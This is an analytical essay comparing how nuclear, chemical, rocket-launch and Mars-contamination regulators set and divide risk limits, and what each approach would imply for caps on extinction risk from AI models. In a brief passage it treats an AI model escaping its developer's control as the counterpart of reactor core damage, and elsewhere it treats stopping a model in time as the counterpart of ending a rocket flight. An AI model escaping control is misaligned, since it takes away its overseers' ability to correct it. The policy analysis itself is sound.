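On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The tsunami that followed disabled most of its backup generators. Three of the six reactors had been running, and all three lost cooling and melted down over the next few days. Reactor 4 had no fuel in its core, but hydrogen from reactor 3 reached its building through shared pipes and exploded. Sharing equipment also prevented damage, since one air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived and also powered reactor 5, so neither melted down.

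Suppose three reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 risk of core damage per year. The chance that all three suffer core damage in the same year is one in a trillion if their accidents are independent, and 1 in 10,000 if the only possible cause is a flood that disables all three. But the chance that at least one does is lower with the flood, at 1 in 10,000 instead of about 3 in 10,000. So for a given risk per reactor, a common cause makes accidents less frequent but increases the number of reactors damaged in each one.

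Although extinction can happen only once, site limits are still relevant to it because separate assessments can miss some of the risk. An analyst who studied only reactor 4 at Fukushima Daiichi would have had little reason to include hydrogen from reactor 3. Separate assessments of AI models could similarly miss dangers that arise from several models together.

Canada has a particular reason to assess whole sites, since its large stations in Ontario have groups of reactors that share safety systems. Ontario Power Generation assessed its Pickering station this way after Fukushima. The NRC has also tried the approach as a proof of concept, covering stored spent fuel as well as reactors. Its analysts looked for everything the units had in common, estimated how strongly each connection could link failures in different units, and used the results to calculate how often several cores would be damaged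 together.

A whole-site figure is harder to calculate than a single-reactor figure, and even a single-reactor figure can leave out something important. Wallis recalls that before Three Mile Island, analysts assumed operators would easily work out what was going wrong during certain accidents.

### An old reactor beside a new one

The advisory committee also concluded that a site whose risk already exceeded the safety goals should get no new reactors. Sites where nobody planned to build would need no assessment, because the NRC already considered their plants adequately safe. Powers and Sieber found it remarkable that their colleagues would accept any number of old reactors on a site, but would object to even one if a company wanted to add a safer reactor.

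Suppose an old reactor exposes its neighbors to 120% of the site limit and a new one would add 2%. The committee's rule would block the new reactor and leave the old one running. The company might then build elsewhere, exposing people who had no reactor nearby, or not build at all. If the new reactor would have allowed the old one to close earlier, the rule would leave the neighbors at greater risk. Powers and Sieber also pointed out that old reactors have a finite life even with renewed licenses, so the excess would be temporary.

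But the extra 2% would fall on people who already bear more risk than the limit allows. A regulator who looked only at each addition would have to approve the tenth new reactor as readily as the first. The NRC staff's proposal partly avoided both problems, because old reactors would not block new ones but the new ones would have to share a limit. A regulator could also approve the new reactor on condition that the old one closes by a fixed date.

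That last solution would be easier to apply to many AI models than to reactors. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within a day, which could make room for a safer successor. Once other people have downloaded a model, however, the developer cannot withdraw it, so it would use up part of a shared budget indefinitely.

### A reactor as a model, a developer or the whole industry

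Canada's limit for a large release is one in a million per year, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*. The table also includes the American limit and the French one, which is one in 10 million. The figures are only roughly comparable because not all countries define a large release the same way. To apply Canada's limit to the reference scenario, we have to decide what corresponds to a reactor.

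| A reactor corresponds to | Years that count over the 20-year period | Total risk at the US limit | Total risk at Canada's limit | Total risk at France's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a model | 400 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| a developer | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| the whole industry | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The permitted total varies by a factor of 20 with the choice of unit and by a factor of 100 with the choice of country. Treating a model as a reactor makes sense if regulators approve one model at a time. A developer is more like a site, since its models may share staff, security and training methods.

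Only the last row fits a limit that protects a person. ONR adds up the risk from every facility on a site because all of them can harm the same neighbor, and any AI developer that caused extinction would likewise kill everyone. The British bands would then allow the whole industry a total risk of 1 in 500 over 20 years at the upper limit and 1 in 50,000 at the lower one. ONR's limits for accidents with 100 or more deaths would give 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500,000 over the same period, and they do not become stricter above 100 deaths.

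The American goal for prompt deaths could apply to AI in two ways. If AI is allowed to add 0.1% to a person's risk of accidental death, the limit on extinction is about 1 in 3 million per year, or 1 in 150,000 over the 20 years. If AI is instead allowed to add 0.1% to the risk of extinction from other causes, the limit depends on an estimate of that risk. The Stern Review's assumption of 0.1% per year would give a limit of 1 in a million per year, the same as Canada's limit for a large release.

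An annual limit can also hide a short period of high risk. If a model's entire risk for the year falls in its first week, the risk during that week is 52 times the weekly average. ONR does not let operators justify a peak in risk by its short duration alone. Except in special circumstances, it also wants them to avoid any peak that would exceed the upper limit if it lasted. Humanity's overall chance of survival depends only on the total risk, but a developer who knows when the peak occurs can add extra safeguards when they would help most.

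The core damage limit has no obvious counterpart in the table, because core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. The same is true of the meltdown figure that the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses to argue for a limit on AI extinction risk. A closer AI equivalent of core damage would be a model escaping its developer's control without causing a catastrophe. A limit on such escapes would be easier to check than a limit on extinction, because escapes can happen more than once.

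## Cancer-causing chemicals: limits over a human lifetime

Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals usually state their limits per human lifetime, not per year. A typical limit applies to the extra chance of developing cancer from 70 years of exposure to one chemical. The best-known figure is one in a million, which people often quote without mentioning that it is per lifetime.

### The American range

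The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a range of lifetime cancer risks from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. As with the British nuclear bands, a risk above the range is usually too high and one below it usually needs no action. Within the range, the EPA also considers matters such as cost. For air pollutants, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives a level of 1 in 10,000 for people living within 50 kilometers of a plant and 1 in a million for the general public.

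*Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) lists several regulatory uses of a one-in-a-million threshold for added lifetime cancer risk. The EPA has to consider tightening its emission standards for an industry if a pollutant adds more than this to the risk of the most exposed person. It does not require cleanup of an abandoned waste site if the added risk is below the threshold. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same threshold to certain food additives, based on the risk to someone who consumes more than 90% of people do.

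Econlib, an economics website, traces the one-in-a-million limit to the FDA's search for a number that was essentially zero. It also points out that the average person has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour. A chemical that added one in a million per hour would therefore double the average person's risk of death, while one that added the same amount over a lifetime would barely change it.

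Workers get less protection. According to Adler, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a whole working life is substantially below 1 in 1,000. By contrast, the National Academies report that OSHA's research counterpart called in 1976 for no detectable exposure to proven carcinogens, and zero is the only limit that stays the same whatever unit is used.

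### A factor of 70

One in a million over 70 years is about 1.4 in 100 million per year. Someone who mistook the lifetime limit for an annual one would permit 70 times as much risk, or about 1 in 14,000 over a lifetime.

The mistake is easy to make because annual and lifetime limits appear side by side. Adler's list also includes the American safety goal for prompt deaths from nuclear accidents, which Adler puts at 1 in 2 million per year. Over 70 years that comes to 35 in a million, which is 35 times the EPA's one in a million per lifetime, even though the annual figure looks half as large. The British nuclear limit below which a risk is broadly acceptable, one in a million per year, is 70 times looser than the lower end of the EPA's range. It is much closer to the upper end, 1 in 10,000 per lifetime, which is about 1.4 in a million per year.

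The annual figure is only an average, since the risk varies from year to year and many cancers appear decades after the exposure that caused them. The chemical limits also apply to cases of cancer, many of which patients survive, whereas the nuclear goal for prompt deaths covers only deaths.

### Impurities in medicines

Medicines contain traces of the chemicals that manufacturers use to make them, and some of these are mutagenic, meaning they can damage DNA and so cause cancer. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023), the current version of an international standard, sets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms of an impurity per day for medicines that patients take for more than ten years. This limit corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000.

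To estimate the risk from a dose, toxicologists start with the dose that gives tumors to half of the test animals and assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose. A dose 50,000 times smaller then carries a risk of 1 in 100,000. To be cautious, they use the most sensitive species and the most sensitive part of the body. The guideline calls the risk figure "highly hypothetical" and puts the most likely increase in cancer at much less than 1 in 100,000. Even without this exposure, more than one person in three develops cancer.

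The guideline defines a lifetime as 25,550 days, or 70 years. At 1.5 micrograms a day, a patient would take in 38.3 milligrams of the impurity over that time. The guideline assumes that the risk depends on this total, so it allows more of the impurity per day when patients take a medicine for a shorter time.

| Length of treatment | Daily limit for one impurity | Most a patient could take in |
|---|---|---|
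| up to 1 month | 120 micrograms | 3.6 milligrams |
| 1 to 12 months | 20 micrograms | 7.3 milligrams |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 micrograms | 36.5 milligrams |
| more than 10 years | 1.5 micrograms | 38.3 milligrams |

Scaling the lifetime limit in proportion to the length of treatment would allow nearly 1,300 micrograms a day for a month, so for the shortest treatments the guideline is about ten times stricter than its own formula. It also counts only the days on which the patient takes the medicine, so a weekly medicine taken for two years counts as 104 days of treatment and falls under the limit for 1 to 12 months.

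The permitted risk also depends on the expected benefit. In early clinical trials, before anyone has shown that the drug works, the limit is 1 in 1,000,000. Regulators can allow more than 1 in 100,000 when the disease is severe or patients have few alternatives.

### A drink of water and a lifetime of gasoline vapor

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an OSHA rule that would have cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukemia, and OSHA maintained that no level of exposure was absolutely safe. The Court ruled that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". But if the odds were one in a thousand that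 regularly inhaling gasoline vapor containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

The two figures are a million-fold apart, but the first is per drink and the second covers regular exposure. Eight drinks a day for 70 years is about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 4,900, which is a fifth of the risk from the vapor but about twice the upper end of the EPA's range. If 300 million people drank this much, the water would kill almost 900 of them a year.

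Measuring the risk from gasoline vapor per breath reverses the comparison. If a worker inhales the vapor for 2,000 hours a year over a 45-year career, at 15 breaths a minute, that is 81 million breaths. A total risk of one in a thousand is then 1 in 81 billion per breath, so one breath of the vapor would be about 80 times safer than one drink of the water.

Risk researchers have criticized the Court's comparison for this reason. They suggest that the justices probably meant a risk of one in a billion per lifetime, to match the lifetime figure for gasoline, and explained the example badly. If so, a single drink would carry a risk of about 1 in 200 trillion.

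Only two other justices joined the part of Stevens's opinion that contains the comparison, but people still cite it. That part also described the requirement to find a significant risk as "not a mathematical straitjacket". In a rule in the Federal Register (2006), OSHA quoted the passage as a broad description of the risks it might find significant. AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health professionals, describes the decision as holding that a lifetime risk of fatal disease above one in a thousand should not be tolerated. But the Court gave one in a thousand only as an example of a risk that OSHA could reasonably call significant, and left the agency to choose the threshold.

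An estimate in the same case shows how much the denominator can affect an argument. An industry witness testified that the existing benzene level would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 for each worker, which is half of the Court's example of a significant risk. The law favors measuring risk over a career, because it requires OSHA to protect an employee regularly exposed "for the period of his working life".

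### One chemical at a time

Most of these limits apply to each chemical separately. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, objects that hundreds of individually insignificant exposures can add up to a significant one. The article cites an estimate that the median American's body contains 1,800 toxic chemicals. If each added a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, the total would be about 1 in 560, and if each added 1 in 10,000, about 16%. These totals are only illustrations, since many of the chemicals do not cause cancer and, as Shrader-Frechette accepts, detecting a chemical does not show that it is doing harm. But by the article's figures, four known or probable carcinogens common in Americans' bodies (arsenic, acrylamide, benzene and DDT) give 83 million people a combined cancer risk above 1 in 1,000.

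Shrader-Frechette was responding to a survey in which Finkel and Johnson asked laypeople what probability of death from a single product they would consider effectively zero. The results supported the customary threshold of one in a million. The researchers had reminded respondents that many small risks can add up, but asked them to judge this one alone. Shrader-Frechette argues that nobody can sensibly call a single risk negligible without knowing roughly how many others there are. Finkel and Johnson's narrower question is easier to answer, but a regulator who applies the answer to each chemical separately still has no limit on the total risk.

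Adler doubts that such cutoffs have any basis in ideal moral theory. A perfectly rational regulator who wanted to maximize expected welfare would weight every risk in proportion to its probability, with no cutoff at one in a million. Adler thinks the best remaining defense is that ignoring small risks saves effort for regulators with limited time and ability. That defense is weakest where small risks are numerous, because a regulator who ignores each of them also ignores their sum.

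Regulators have tried several ways of adding up exposures. At waste sites, the EPA commonly adds the cancer risks from the chemicals present. Since 1996, US law has required it to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. For one family of insecticides that attack the nervous system, the EPA converted each dose into an equivalent dose of a single reference pesticide and added the results across food, drinking water and household use.

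The guideline on medicines limits some impurities jointly as well as individually. Two impurities in a long-term medicine may each reach 1.5 micrograms a day, but if the manufacturer's specification lists three or more, their total may not exceed 5 micrograms a day. Ten impurities are therefore limited to a third of what ten separate limits would allow. The joint limit does not cover impurities already known to cause cancer, which have their own limits, or chemicals that form as the finished medicine ages. It also applies to each active ingredient separately, so the total allowed for a patient who takes five medicines can be five times as high.

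Adding up risks requires an estimate for each chemical, and often there is none. According to Shrader-Frechette, 95% of the toxic chemicals registered in the United States remain untested. Adding the individual risks can also underestimate the total if chemicals make each other more harmful.

### Whose lifetime?

A lifetime limit on AI could refer to the lifetime of a person, a model, a company or humanity. The table applies three chemical limits to the reference scenario. It assumes a lifetime of 70 years for a person, one year for a model, the scenario's full 20 years for a company and a million years for humanity, which is roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts.

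| Whose lifetime | Lifetimes in the scenario | Total risk at one in a million | Total risk at 1 in 100,000 | Total risk at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person's | 0.29 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in a million | 3 in 100,000 |
| a model's | 400 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25 |
| a company's | 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| humanity's | 0.00002 | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million |

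A person's lifetime is the unit closest to the one the chemical limits use. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's total includes the risks from all five developers. A limit of one in a million per lifetime therefore permits a total risk of about 3 in 10 million over 20 years. Applying the same limit to each model would permit 1,400 times as much.

But in the first row, the whole AI industry counts as one chemical. A regulator who followed the usual practice more literally would treat each model as a separate chemical and let it add one in a million to a person's lifetime risk. A model in service for only one year could use its whole allowance in that year, just as a medicine taken for a short time may contain more of an impurity per day than one taken for life. The 400 models could then add a total of 1 in 2,500, although the limit would still officially be per human lifetime.

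The first row also assumes that AI continues after the 20 years and will need the rest of the allowance. If the industry were certain to close then, a regulator could let it use the full one in a million during the 20 years.

A company's lifetime is a poor unit because companies can choose when it ends. If every developer closed after ten years and a successor took over its models, the total permitted risk would double without any change in the technology.

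A limit over humanity's lifetime is by far the strictest, but nobody knows how long humanity will last, and AI itself might end it. A limit over a person's lifetime avoids this problem, but it starts again with each generation. An industry that always stayed within one in a million per 70 years could create a total extinction risk of about 1 in 7,000 over 10,000 years.

A regulator would also have to decide what it means for AI to add to a person's risk. Adler distinguishes two readings of the chemical limits. They could apply to the difference between a person's chance of dying with and without the exposure, or to the chance that the exposure itself kills the person. The two are nearly the same for a pollutant, but they could differ greatly for an AI system that had a 3 in a million chance of causing extinction and reduced the risk of extinction from pandemics by 2.5 in a million. With a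 net added risk of 0.5 in a million, the system would meet a limit of one in a million on the first reading, but its risk would be three times the limit on the second.

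## Launches and falling satellites: limits per launch or per object

A rocket launch resembles the release of an AI model more than a flight hour or a reactor-year does. It is a separate event on a known date, one company is responsible for it, and a regulator can approve or refuse it beforehand. US limits on public risk apply separately to each launch and each returning object. This mattered little when launches were rare, but companies now plan to let thousands of satellites a year fall back into the atmosphere.

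### The limit for one launch

The FAA's main safety rule for the commercial launches it licenses is 14 CFR 450.101. The current text, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limits each launch to 0.0001 expected casualties across the whole public, counting both serious injuries and deaths. It also limits any member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million per launch.

Before the FAA combined debris, toxic release and blast under one limit, it allowed each hazard to pose a risk of up to one in a million to any one person (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Combining them cut a person's total permitted risk from three in a million to one in a million, but slightly raised the limit for the public as a whole.

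Neither limit caps the total risk over a year or at a launch site. If the same person were the most exposed at 100 launches in a year, each exactly at the individual limit, that person's risk would be about 1 in 10,000 for the year. British regulators treat any higher annual risk as unacceptable for someone living near a nuclear site.

The risk limit applies separately to the launch and the re-entry of a vehicle that reaches orbit and later returns. An AI developer could argue that testing a model internally, releasing it and updating it are three separate operations. If each had its own limit, the total permitted risk would triple without any change in the model.

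### Casualties and accidents

To calculate expected casualties, engineers multiply each possible number of casualties by its probability and add up the results. A launch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person is exactly at the limit, as is one with a 1 in a million chance of hurting 100 people. A rocket that explodes on 1 launch in 20 can also comply if each explosion causes no more than 0.002 casualties on average, for instance because nearly all the debris falls into empty sea.

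For debris that falls on people outdoors, the expected number of casualties is close to the probability of at least one, because a single piece rarely hits several people. For aircraft, the two figures can be very different. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), which Congress requested, puts the chance that falling debris would hurt or kill someone on an aircraft in 2021 at 0.1%, but in the underlying study 0.001 is the expected number of casualties. The chance of an aircraft being brought down was only about 1 in 119,000. The expected number is about 120 times higher because the analysts assumed 120 people on board.

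### Thousands of satellites within the limit

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research group, did the study for the FAA. It assumed that companies would complete 12 large constellations by 2035, with 54,902 satellites in low orbits. About 9,800 of these would re-enter each year at random places along their orbits, and other satellites would replace them.

The analysts also had to estimate how much of each satellite would reach the ground. They started from a NASA prediction for a 560-kilogram Iridium communications satellite and scaled the amount of dangerous debris in proportion to each satellite's mass. They assumed that buildings would not shelter anyone.

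On these assumptions, 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the ground each year and cause about 0.6 casualties, compared with about 0.07 from all re-entries in 2021. More than 85% of the risk in 2035 would come from Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites. An average of 0.61 casualties a year means roughly a 46% chance of at least one injury or death, though the FAA at one point describes it as a 61% chance of a death.

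Most of this risk would come from satellites that comply with the limit. In the study, a satellite from Starlink's planned second generation has a casualty risk of about 1 in 15,500 when it falls, below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But about 6,000 would fall each year, for a total of almost 0.4 expected casualties a year.

A limit per object can track total casualties poorly. The same study covers a much smaller constellation, proposed by Theia Holdings, of 120 satellites weighing three tons each. Ten would fall each year, and by the study's method each would exceed the limit about fourfold. Together, the ten would cause about 0.004 casualties a year, roughly a hundredth of the total for second-generation Starlink. Yet the limit would require changes to the Theia satellites and not to Starlink's.

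The same problem would arise if AI regulators set a limit for each model. A developer that replaced one general model with 60 specialized versions could claim 60 separate limits instead of one, and each version could meet its limit more easily than the original.

By the study's figures, any one person on the ground in 2035 would still have only about a 1 in 13 billion chance per year of being hit. The FAA considers individual risk the better measure when casualties are this rare.

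### SpaceX's reply

SpaceX rejected the projection in a letter dated October 9, 2023. According to a CNN story carried by KTVZ, the company called the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate". It mainly objected that its satellites burn up completely. AVweb's *SpaceX denies public at risk from Starlink debris* reports that the company also criticized the use of a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up.

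The FAA had already noted in its report that the increase in risk would be minimal if no Starlink debris survived re-entry, and it recommended establishing definitively whether any does. The other constellations in the study would cause about 0.08 casualties a year, close to the 2021 figure for all re-entries.

SpaceX's objection to the figure of 0.6 is strong, since nearly all of that figure depends on debris that nobody had then shown to exist. But the objection does not apply to adding up the risks. The total is zero for any number of satellites if each one's risk is zero, but large if each one's risk is 1 in 15,500. Both values meet the limit for a single satellite, so the limit alone gives nobody a reason to find out which is right.

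Later evidence mostly supports SpaceX, though not the claim that nothing survives. In The Narwhal, the astronomer Samantha Lawler says Starlink satellites seem to burn up well, but mentions one piece found on a farm in Saskatchewan. In a 2026 status report to its regulator, SpaceX still maintained that its satellites pose no calculable risk to life on the ground. Starlink has also tested steering satellites toward the open ocean, which would reduce the danger even if some debris survives.

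### A decade of falling rockets

Rocket stages are a clearer case because large parts of them survive reentry. Companies and governments often leave a rocket's upper stage in orbit after it has delivered its satellites, and it later falls at an unpredictable place. Byers, Wright and colleagues (2022) put the chance of falling stages causing one or more casualties over a decade at roughly 10% in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, published in *Nature Astronomy*, and in a companion paper with the same title.

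They made the estimate in two ways. First, they counted 651 abandoned rocket bodies whose orbits pass low enough for them to fall within the coming decades. They combined the orbits with a map of world population and assumed that each re-entry spreads lethal debris over ten square meters. This gave about 0.1 expected casualties. Second, they projected the previous 30 years of re-entries forward by ten years, which gave 0.06. UBC's announcement, *Space rocket junk could have deadly consequences unless governments act*, therefore gives a range of 6 to 10%.

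Only the lower figure strictly covers ten years, because the first method does not specify when the rocket bodies will fall. But the true risk could easily be higher, because the number of launches was growing and another method of estimating debris gave an average of 23 square meters per rocket body instead of ten. With that area, the 6% becomes about 13%. No casualties had been reported over the previous 30 years, but this is weak evidence that the estimate is too high, because by the same method the chance of at least one in that time was only about 14%.

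About 40 rocket bodies a year fall uncontrolled, or 400 a decade, the same as the number of models in the reference scenario. If each posed a risk exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, together they would cause 0.04 expected casualties. The estimate of 0.06 is higher partly because many rocket bodies exceed the limit. Byers and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of those that fell between 2010 and 2020 did.

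Governments often waive the limit when compliance would be expensive. The US Air Force waived its debris requirements for 37 of 66 launches between 2011 and 2018. NASA granted seven waivers between 2008 and 2018, including one for a launch with an estimated casualty risk of 1 in 600, as much as 16 or 17 launches at the limit.

A rocket body can also meet the limit at launch and exceed it years later, because more people live beneath its orbit by the time it falls. An AI model could have a similar problem if its developer assessed it only at release and customers later connected it to more critical systems.

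Byers and colleagues want governments to require controlled re-entries into remote parts of the ocean. Controlled re-entries need extra fuel and engines that can restart, so a country that required them alone could put its own launch companies at a disadvantage. They compare the problem to oil tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, the United States required double hulls on new tankers calling at its ports, and an international requirement followed in 1992.

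### Rules for whole constellations

A single FAA license can authorize many launches, but the agency checks each launch against the same safety criteria. The agency told Congress in a report that "the number of launches does not matter", though it does consider their cumulative effects when it reviews their environmental impact.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the main US regulator of satellites. In an order published in the Federal Register (2020), it adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the casualty risk from each spacecraft and asked for comments on further casualty rules. The FAA says that companies with large constellations preferred to keep assessing satellites individually, while other commenters wanted a cumulative assessment. By 2023 the FCC had set no limit on the cumulative risk.

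The FCC has since rewritten its licensing rules, in a decision that DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) dates to July 22, 2026. The FCC (2026) announcement emphasizes simpler licensing and a duty to share tracking data, not a cap on casualties. An accompanying FCC (2026) statement envisions companies operating "hundreds of thousands of satellites". A constellation of 100,000 satellites that each last five years would have 20,000 re-entries a year. If each re-entry carried the maximum allowed casualty risk of 1 in 10,000, they would cause two casualties a year on average.

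The US government's debris guidelines have recommended since 2019 that constellations of 100 or more satellites limit their cumulative casualty risk. The guidelines give no numerical limit and do not specify whether to add up the risk over a year or over the constellation's whole life. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, advises companies to evaluate the annual risk of their whole system but sets a limit only for individual spacecraft.

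European limits also apply to single objects. Byers and colleagues report that France, the European Space Agency and Japan all use the figure of 1 in 10,000. International guidelines endorsed by the United Nations say only that surviving debris should not pose an "undue risk". SatNews (2026) reports that Canada's new license conditions require operators of such constellations to bring satellites down in a controlled way within five years of the end of their working lives. This could substantially reduce the total risk, but it does not cap it.

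The FAA's report lists several obstacles to an annual limit. A regulator would have to choose how to allocate the permitted risk. It could allocate it first come, first served, or divide it equally among that year's applicants, who would then all have to apply at the start of the year. It could also use a rolling average. It would have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it is launched or the year it is expected to fall, though the year of the fall may be very uncertain. The FAA also has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad, so an American limit would cover only part of the danger.

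### The launch limit applied to AI models

If a model release corresponds to a launch, the limits apply to each of the 400 models in the reference scenario. The result depends on which limit a regulator borrows and how the regulator interprets the number.

| Reading of the launch rule | Permitted chance of extinction per model | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 as a probability of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | about 4% |
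| one in a million for the most exposed person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 expected deaths among eight billion people | 1 in 80 trillion | about 5 in a trillion |

All three rows use one model as the exposure unit. The first and last also use the same number, but their totals differ by a factor of about eight billion because the first counts the severity of extinction as one event and the last counts it as eight billion deaths. Even changing the unit from models to copy-hours would make a smaller difference, a factor of 876 million, because each model in the scenario accumulates that many copy-hours.

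The first reading is easy to adopt by accident. The rule limits expected casualties, but *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the limit for the whole public in log odds, a way of writing probabilities. Treating the limit as a probability of extinction would allow each model 800,000 expected deaths, while a launch is allowed 0.0001 expected casualties. It would also exceed the rule's limit for individuals by a factor of 100, because everyone would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

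The last reading follows the rule most closely, but no test could show that a model's chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 80 trillion. Launch engineers have an easier task because they can estimate casualties from the paths of falling debris and maps of where people live.

Launch operators must also protect people outside the areas they control from high-consequence events, a requirement that depends less on tiny probabilities. One way is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, however unlikely, would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened, a limit that extinction could never meet. Operators can instead demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough or have a way of ending the flight before it endangers the public. For an AI developer, the equivalent of ending the flight would be stopping a model in time, which engineers can at least partly test.

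## Mars contamination: one limit divided among countries and missions

No launch rule caps the combined risk from everybody's launches. In the 1960s, space scientists set a combined cap on a different risk, that of spacecraft carrying microbes from Earth to Mars. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, recommended limiting the probability of contaminating Mars to one in a thousand over the whole period in which scientists would search for life there. Every country's missions counted toward that limit. Like extinction, the first contamination of Mars could happen only once, and it would probably be irreversible.

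### Why one in a thousand?

NASA at first wanted no risk of contamination. In 1959 it ordered the sterilization of any spacecraft that might hit another world. According to NASA's history *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), the agency soon found that it could not kill every microbe on board without endangering the equipment, so it had to decide how much risk to accept.

A COSPAR study group met in Florence in 1964 to recommend limits. Its report, in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*, argues that any experiment able to detect life on Mars would also detect microbes from Earth, so contamination would make a positive result meaningless. The microbes might also spread and destroy whatever lived there. The group calculated that if one microbe divided every 30 days and none of its descendants died, they would match the Earth's bacterial population within eight years. Contamination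 might prevent most biological research on a planet, though most geological research could continue.

The limit therefore protected a research program, and only until the program was finished. In *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) describe the corresponding 99.9% chance of keeping Mars clean as a measure of commitment to that goal. They were willing to suppose that this commitment was uncertain by a factor of 100.

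Sources date the limit differently. According to NASA, a COSPAR subcommittee recommended it in May 1966 and the agency adopted the same figure in September 1967. *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), a report from the US National Research Council, quotes it from a COSPAR decision of 1969. The period it covered also changed. The 1964 group had in mind about a decade of exploration, while the 1969 decision covered the 20 years from 1968 to 1988.

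### From a total to a limit for each spacecraft

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman had already worked out how to turn a total of one in a thousand into limits for individual spacecraft. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, goes through their calculation. In simplified form it is

total risk = (landings × chance of releasing a live microbe × chance that it grows and spreads) + (flybys and orbiters × chance of hitting Mars by accident)

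Sagan and Coleman gave half of the budget, or 1 in 2,000, to each of the two terms in the sum. They expected 30 unsterilized flybys and orbiters, which would presumably contaminate Mars if they hit it. Dividing 1 in 2,000 by 30 gives each spacecraft a limit of 1 in 60,000.

For the landers, Sagan and Coleman put the chance that a released microbe would grow and spread at 1 in 100. They wanted 1,200 biological experiments and expected each lander to carry 20, which suggests 60 landers. In *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan likewise recall that the standard assumed as many as 60 missions. But the critique points out that the 1,200 were meant to be successful experiments. Sagan and Coleman thought only about one in ten would work and suit the conditions on Mars. At that rate, a lander would complete fewer than two successful experiments,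 and the program would need about 740 launches. The budget would then allow each landing a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of releasing a live microbe. Sagan and Coleman's published limits were more than twice as lax, largely because they used the wrong kind of logarithm.

COSPAR's group used the same method with slightly different inputs. According to Sagan and colleagues, each member present gave a best guess for every quantity in the formula. The group settled on limits of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a lander carries a live microbe and 3 in 100,000 for the chance that an unsterilized flyby or orbiter hits Mars.

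According to the critique, these limits imply about 555 lander launches. If COSPAR had expected 30 in the decade, which the critique considers more reasonable, it could have allowed each lander a 1 in 600 chance of carrying a live microbe, about 17 times the limit it chose, without changing the total. When the forecast is too high, each mission is held to a stricter limit than the total requires, because part of the allowed risk is reserved for missions that never fly. A forecast that is too low lets the missions together exceed the total even if each one complies. By 1981 the United States had landed two spacecraft on Mars and had put off further exploration until the 1990s.

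### The American share and Viking

Until 1966, COSPAR set contamination limits for individual missions. It then divided the total allowed risk among countries and let them apportion their shares among their own missions. The United States and the Soviet Union received 44% each, and all other countries together received the remaining 12%. A new spacefaring country would therefore have had to share the 12% with other newcomers, without reducing the two superpowers' shares.

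NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions according to their type and the number of similar flights expected. A contractor, Exotech, tracked the probability that past missions had contaminated each planet and how much of the allowance remained for future missions.

The largest part of the American share went to Viking, a pair of spacecraft, each with an orbiter and a lander, that NASA launched to Mars in 1975. NASA first allowed each spacecraft a 7.2 in 100,000 chance of contaminating Mars, then raised the allowance to 2 in 10,000 for the pair because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had been successful.

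| Budget for | Permitted probability of contaminating Mars | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| all countries | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| the United States | 0.44 in 1,000 | 44% |
| both Viking spacecraft | 0.2 in 1,000 | 20% |
| one Viking spacecraft | 0.1 in 1,000 | 10% |

Each spacecraft's allowance was divided further among the possible sources of contamination. *Post-Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study* (Wolfson, 1977) lists these sources, including the upper stage of the rocket, the protective cap around the lander, the orbiter and the lander itself. Engineers assumed that any impact by the large unsterilized parts would contaminate Mars, so they had to make an impact unlikely enough to stay within the allowance. They aimed the upper stage to miss the planet and put the orbiter on a path that would not decay too soon.

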